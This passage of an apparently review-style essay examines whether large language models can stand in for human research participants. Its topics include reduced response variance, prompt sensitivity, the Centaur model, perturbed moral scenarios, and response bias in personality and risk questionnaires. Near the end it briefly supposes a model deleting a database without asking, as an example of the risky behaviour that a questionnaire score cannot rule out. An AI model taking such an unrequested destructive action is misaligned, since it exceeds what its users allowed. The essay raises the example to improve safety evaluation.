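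On financial risk, both kinds of agent were less cautious than the people they represented. GPT-4o, however, was more cautious than people in all four cities. No single correction for excessive caution could therefore work across models and tasks.

Garzón and colleagues also built agents from an American survey to repeat an earlier study of retirement saving. Financial knowledge, attention to the future and risk tolerance together explained 59% of the variation in saving among people and 81% among the demographic agents, so the simulated savers were much more predictable than real ones. The demographic agents reproduced the separate effect of each trait but none of the ways the traits modified one another's effects. The survey-anchored agents showed some interactions, but one had the wrong sign and another was absent from the human data.

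*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (Qiu, Brisebois and Sun, 2025) uses a word task that isolates the problem of variety particularly well. The human data came from 106 people who had named as many words beginning with F as they could in a minute. The researchers then tested 34 models in 45 configurations, telling each simulated participant the age, education and number of correct words of a real one. A model could therefore match the average number of words just by following instructions, and most did. The people produced 476 different words between them, while the most varied model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226.

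Newer models often produced less variety than older ones. GPT-5.2 reached 158 different words at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 3 Pro reached only 73. Qiu and colleagues also drew each simulated participant from a randomly chosen model, but the mixture was still less varied than human responses because the models' vocabularies overlapped heavily. The next generation of models may not solve this problem by itself.

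The same narrowing shows up in opinion surveys. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), the standard deviation of simulated answers to the World Values Survey was on average about 24% of the human one. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which digital twins varied less than humans on 154 of 164 outcomes.

### What a narrow spread does to a study

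Too little spread can ruin a study plan even when the averages are perfect. In the example at the start of this section, the two age groups differ by 1 point and the standard deviation is 2.5. Psychologists usually divide the difference by the standard deviation to get an effect size, here 0.4. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly this many people per group:

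> n = 15.7 / d²

That gives 98 people per group. Suppose a simulation returns the correct averages of 5 and 4 but a standard deviation of only 1. The effect size becomes 1.0, and the formula gives 16 people per group. A real study of that size would have about a 20% chance of detecting the difference, so the psychologist would probably miss it and might conclude that age doesn't matter, even though the simulation got the age difference exactly right. If the simulated spread were 24% of the human one, as in the World Values Survey comparison, the formula would give about six people per group.

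A researcher could increase the spread of simulated answers to match human data. This helps with one question at a time, but people also combine answers across questions in characteristic ways. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tests whether simulated samples cover the range of answer combinations found among respondents in two surveys. No model reached the human level. Under the main settings, all of them did worse than a simple baseline that draws each answer independently of the others.

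### How much depends on the researcher's choices

Wulff and Mata warn that answers shift with the prompt and the model version, and the effect of the prompt can be large. Li and colleagues used three slightly different introductions, such as "answer the following survey as" and "take the perspective of" an adult in Sweden. With one introduction, the older Swedes simulated by GPT-5.6 Terra were 1.70 points less lonely than the younger ones, while with another they were 0.90 points lonelier.

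Jamie Cummins, a psychologist at Bern and Oxford, examined such choices systematically in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*. He took 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on belief in a just world and one on feelings toward Black and white Americans, and simulated them in 252 ways, using nine models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini. The two scales correlated at 0.26 in the human data and at anywhere from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. One version of GPT-3.5 came close, at 0.24, but raising its randomness setting from 1 to 1.5 changed the result to −0.18.

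Some of this range is less alarming than it looks, because 85 people is a small sample. When Cummins split the human data in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, and the simulations were off by 0.26. But the configuration that most often did better than the human half used no demographic information, which is odd because the method is supposed to work by describing people.

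Cummins also reran one of the tests from Argyle and colleagues' work on silicon voters, using 500 of the original survey's respondents and 66 configurations. Argyle and colleagues' simulated data had reproduced the pattern of associations among survey answers with a correlation of 0.72. Across the configurations that gave usable results, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The best configuration here was among the weaker ones for the two questionnaires, so researchers can't rely on settings that worked in someone else's study.

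He suggests choosing the settings on one part of the human data and testing them on the rest. This worked fairly well with the 500 survey respondents, where the correlation fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. It failed with the 85 people, where the best configuration missed the correlation by 0.003 in the half used to choose it and by 0.381 in the other half.

Validating simulated answers by subgroup is difficult in practice because dividing a human sample by age, gender and country quickly produces groups of 40 or fewer. In groups that small, a close match between simulated and real answers may be due to chance. The check that Wulff and Mata ask for therefore needs a lot of human data from the people who are hardest to recruit.

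## What resemblance to people shows about a model

Suppose an LLM with no persona fills in a risk questionnaire and scores like a cautious person. The score shows that the model is cautious, and will act cautiously when given money to invest or a server to run, only if the match with people doesn't come from a memorized test, the answer format or the wording of the prompt. The match must also come from a disposition or a way of deciding like a person's, because otherwise there is little reason to expect human-like behavior in new situations.

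Simulated participants are most useful where nobody has the human answers yet, so a psychologist who uses them has to trust the model in new situations. This holds even if the psychologist cares only whether the answers are right, not what happens inside the model.

### Why "just a next-token predictor" is not a refutation

Some critics would reject the inference because they think a program that predicts text can't have anything like a mind. Hussain, Mata and Wulff answer this objection in a 2025 rebuttal. They use the label "Justaism" for claims that LLMs are "just" something simple, when the critic never says which capacity the models lack.

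Hussain and colleagues dispute the most common form of the claim, that a system trained only to predict the next token can't be doing anything as complex as thinking. They argue that a simple objective can produce a complicated system, and that one could equally call humans "next-child producers", since evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction. They concede that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than online text and may have favored goals more conducive to cognition. But people wrote most of the training text, and they had reasons for what they wrote, so a network that models those reasons should predict the text better. Several respected theories also describe the brain as a prediction machine. And most current models have had further training with human feedback or rule-based rewards, so it is often false that they learned only to predict tokens.

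Other critics say that an LLM is just a machine. This is logically valid if cognition is human by definition, but Hussain and colleagues find that definition unproductive. Animal researchers learned a good deal by extending concepts such as emotion and self-awareness beyond humans. A more moderate critic might demand very strong evidence of cognition, because people readily see thought in simple programs. Hussain and colleagues accept that danger but point to the opposite bias of seeing human thought as too special for any other system to share.

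They ask for modesty about human cognition, the same standards for people and models, and clear empirical benchmarks. They make no positive case for or against LLM cognition, adopt no definition of it, and set aside whether it would be human-like. So the rebuttal removes an objection to inferring a disposition from a match, but doesn't support the inference. The comparison with evolution shows that a simple objective can lead to cognition, but not whether next-token prediction has done so. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical treatment, similarly concludes that two common strategies for debunking claims that LLMs have minds are not decisive, often because they assume what they need to prove.

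### Good predictions and poor explanations

In their review, Wulff and Mata warn that a model can predict behavior well by using statistical shortcuts that its outputs don't reveal. They think accuracy may be enough when researchers use a model as a tool for processing data, but not when they offer it as an explanation of cognition. In that case, researchers also have to study what happens inside the model, for example by disabling parts of the network and seeing which abilities suffer, much as neuroscientists learn from brain lesions.

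Wulff and Mata also warn about contamination, which the 2024 tutorial raised as a problem when Llama 2 solved published puzzles it may have seen in training. They suggest registering benchmarks in advance and checking them for overlap with training data, but think investing in open infrastructure may work better.

The rebuttal rejects a poor argument that models lack cognition, and the review rejects a poor argument that models explain human cognition, so the two are consistent. They come closest to conflict over memorization. Hussain and colleagues complain in the rebuttal that critics who attribute a model's success to memory often don't show how much the model relied on it, or why relying on it would rule out cognition, since people also use memory in reasoning tests. The review treats memorization as a threat to the evidence. Both points can be right, because a student who has memorized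 last year's exam may still be thinking, but the teacher can no longer use the grade to predict how the student would do on a new exam.

The rebuttal, however, puts more emphasis on judging cognition by observable behavior, while the review puts more on evidence about internal workings. Behavior can show what a model does but not necessarily how, because different processes can produce the same behavior.

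In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, psychologist Lin (2024) argues that proposals to replace participants with LLMs involve six fallacies: equating token prediction with human intelligence, assuming that a model represents the average human, taking agreement between human and model answers as explanation, anthropomorphizing AI, treating identities as fixed essences, and using models as a primary source of evidence about people. Lin considers close agreement necessary but not sufficient for equivalence, since a digital clock and a mechanical one show the same time by different means. The published version, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, distinguishes functional equivalence (of outputs) from mechanistic equivalence (of processes).

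Lin also argues that LLMs have no minds, partly because a model's words have no connection to sensory experience and it has no intention to communicate. Hussain and colleagues attack similar-sounding claims but explicitly exempt arguments like his, which distinguish linguistic form from meaning. They still disagree with Lin about whether the matter is settled. Lin is close to Wulff and Mata on research practice, since he accepts LLMs as simulation tools and wants human data to confirm what they produce.

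### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Centaur should be a good test of whether a model's resemblance to people can reveal a human-like process. Marcel Binz, a co-author of Mata's 2024 tutorial, led the team that built it. They further trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each session became a text containing the instructions, what the person saw and what the person chose. In one task, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and see how many points they win or lose. Centaur reads the record so far and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

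Wulff and Mata present Centaur as an example of how one model might cover many areas of psychology. It predicts behavior better than traditional task-specific models in decision-making, learning, memory and cognitive control tasks, including some it wasn't trained on. Its internal representations also appear to correspond to brain activity. But Wulff and Mata add that it can fail when a task changes slightly, and that its workings often remain unclear.

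The best new evidence in its favor is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Hussain and Wulff but not Mata. The team assembled nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people and scored each model by the probability it gave to each person's actual response. On tasks absent from its training, Centaur improved the fit by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. The size of the gain is uncertain, but memorized answers alone can't easily explain it.

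Ordinary post-training had the opposite effect. Models trained to follow instructions fitted human responses an average of 0.11 standard deviations worse than the base models they came from, and reasoning models fitted them 0.14 worse. These differences are small, but in the Qwen family the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The post-trained models' more predictable answers couldn't fully explain the worse fit, because their most probable answers were also wrong more often. The 2024 tutorial's advice to simulate participants with chat models now looks doubtful for predicting choices.

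Binz and colleagues also gave the models information about each participant, including age, gender, nationality and education where available. This barely changed the predictions, even in developmental studies where age matters. A model can therefore follow general patterns in human choices without capturing how individuals differ.

### Thirty moral scenarios with a few words changed

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether a match carries over to new material. Dillion and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of 0.95 between human and GPT-3.5 ratings of 464 moral scenarios. Schröder and colleagues changed a few words in 30 of these scenarios, sometimes only a single letter, so that the meaning changed much more than the text. They then had 374 Americans rate either the original or the new versions from −4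 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

These are three of the average ratings, before and after the change:

| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him, then to shave him | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully, then rightfully, convicted prisoners | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbor, then an elderly mosquito | −2.36 to 1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |

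On the original scenarios, all four models correlated with people at 0.97 or higher. On the new ones, the correlation was 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.64 for Llama 3.1 and 0.61 for Centaur. Noise in the human averages can't explain the drop, because close to 190 people rated each version. People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average between the two versions, Centaur's by 1.25 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42.

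Schröder and colleagues conclude that LLMs generalize to similar strings of words and not to similar meanings. That is too strong for Llama and Centaur, which responded to many of the changes. The models are also old, and a newer one may well distinguish "shame" from "shave". The more lasting point is that a nearly perfect match with people's answers on the original scenarios did not show how the models would respond to the new ones.

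Centaur did no better on the moral scenarios than the Llama model it came from, so its training on human choices didn't help there. This is compatible with its gains on unfamiliar experiments, which were transcripts in the format it had trained on, whereas the moral scenarios asked for ratings of deliberately odd sentences. Centaur may have learned regularities that extend across many psychological tasks without learning how people respond to the meaning of a sentence. Salis and Lieto (2026) object more generally to treating human-level performance as evidence of human-like computation, and argue that several major claims for Centaur lack theoretical or empirical justification.

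### Risky choices by 20 models and 360 people

In Mata's field, models often don't even resemble people to begin with. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans choices between two gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and whether respondents read the probabilities or saw a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They also asked the models for different kinds of explanation.

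The models fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models chose almost like an agent that always takes the option with the higher average payoff, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. Conversational models were less consistent and depended heavily on the order and framing of the options. Neither group was much like people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was closest to people, with a correlation of 0.42 with human choices. Conversational models were somewhat more human-like overall, but people were closer to the reasoning models in their sensitivity to order and framing. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference between the two groups.

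Ge and colleagues also estimated a risk parameter that is 1 for a neutral chooser, lower for a cautious one and higher for a risk-seeking one. The estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.95 (slightly cautious) when it was given the probabilities and 1.31 (risk-seeking) when it was given lists of past payoffs. GPT-4.1's estimate rose from 0.51 to 1.12, and the human estimate rose even more, from 0.04 to 1.03. By the standard of consistency that Hussain and colleagues propose, anyone who concludes from such shifts that a model has no real attitude to risk should conclude the same about people.

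The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, chosen to bring out cases where people don't maximize the average payoff, and Ge and colleagues warn that the estimates are imprecise. It can't establish a general risk profile for any model, but it does show that a model's match or mismatch with people on one version of a task may not hold on another.

### When the score comes from the answer format

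Meyer and colleagues tested whether questionnaires and choice tasks measure traits in LLMs at all. They gave 56 models 29 instruments, five for personality and 24 for risk preference, and compared the results with those of large human samples. The risk measures came from an earlier human study that Mata co-wrote, but he is not an author of this one.

The method relies on items that point in opposite directions. "I worry about things" is a forward item for neuroticism, because agreement indicates more of the trait, while "I keep my cool" is a reverse item. A neurotic person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. A respondent who simply favors high numbers agrees with both. Meyer and colleagues write each answer as:

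> answer = m + k × (trait − m) + bias + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, and k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. If F is a respondent's average answer to the forward items and R the average answer to the reverse items, before any rescoring, the estimates are:

> trait = m + (F − R) / 2
>
> bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

A model that answers 4 to every item on a 5-point scale averages 4 on both forward and reverse items. Its trait estimate is therefore 3, the midpoint of the scale, and its bias is 1 point toward high numbers. A person who averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse items has a trait estimate of 4 and no bias.

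A questionnaire with only forward items would give this model a 4, the same score as the person. If it had only reverse items, which researchers score by subtracting the answer from 6, the model would get a 2. The choice of items therefore determines whether the model looks anxious or calm. Five of the 56 models actually behaved this way, giving the same answer to all 300 personality items.

To see which component drives the differences between respondents, Meyer and colleagues correlated F with R across each sample. Among people the correlation is negative, because those who agree with forward items tend to reject reverse ones. Among models it was positive. The share of the differences due to bias is:

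> bias share = (1 + correlation) / 2

For neuroticism, the correlation was 0.68 among models and −0.82 among people, so bias accounted for 84% of the differences between models and 9% of those between people. Across the five personality traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of those between people. These percentages come from the personality inventory alone, not from all 29 instruments.

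Bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. If each model repeats its own number whatever the item, all the items on a questionnaire without reverse items agree with one another, and the standard statistics indicate a reliable measure. Cronbach's alpha, a common index of reliability with a maximum of 1, was 0.85 to 0.96 for the models on instruments with few or no reverse items, but around zero or below on balanced instruments. Across the full set of instruments, items agreed less with one another as the proportion of reverse items rose. This correlation was much stronger among models (r = −0.95) than among people (r = −0.41).

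Choice tasks have the same problem. A model that favors option B looks risk-seeking if the risky gamble is always B and risk-averse if it is always A. Bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality ones. Among open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were barely less biased. Even the leading proprietary models, tested in April and May 2026, gave noticeably different profiles on forward and reverse items.

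Meyer and colleagues tested each model in its default state, with no persona, and always took the most probable answer. Persona prompts and random draws may change the pattern, so their percentages can't be applied directly to a silicon sample. A researcher can test for this by including reverse items and checking whether a simulated retired teacher agrees with both "I enjoy taking risks" and "I avoid risks".

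### Calling a model cautious

Safety evaluators want to know whether a model tends to make risky or harmful choices. If they call it cautious because it scores low on a risk questionnaire where higher numbers always mean more risk-taking, they may have measured a preference for low numbers. That preference doesn't show whether the model would delete a database without asking. A fairer test would balance the items and the option labels, vary the presentation, and check whether the result predicts what the model does in situations like those where people will use it. Meyer and colleagues also suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items, which would be easy, but nobody had tested it.

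None of this shows that models lack dispositions, a conclusion Meyer and colleagues warn against, citing the rebuttal by Hussain, Mata and Wulff. The instruments may be wrong for LLMs, since an item such as "I like to go to parties" makes sense only for someone with a body and a social life. The analysis also concerns differences between models, so a disposition that all of them shared would hardly show up. The models clustered near the midpoint of each trait on the personality inventory, but they could still share a tendency that it doesn't measure, such as the helpfulness that developers train into them.

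Each model's response bias is fairly stable, especially within one questionnaire, so it is a kind of disposition, though not the one the questionnaire is meant to measure. The leading reasoning models in the gambling study are a more useful example of a disposition. They chose the option with the higher average payoff fairly consistently when the order, framing and presentation changed. This looks like a real tendency, at least for those gambles, and an evaluator could use it to predict the models' choices even though people choose quite differently.
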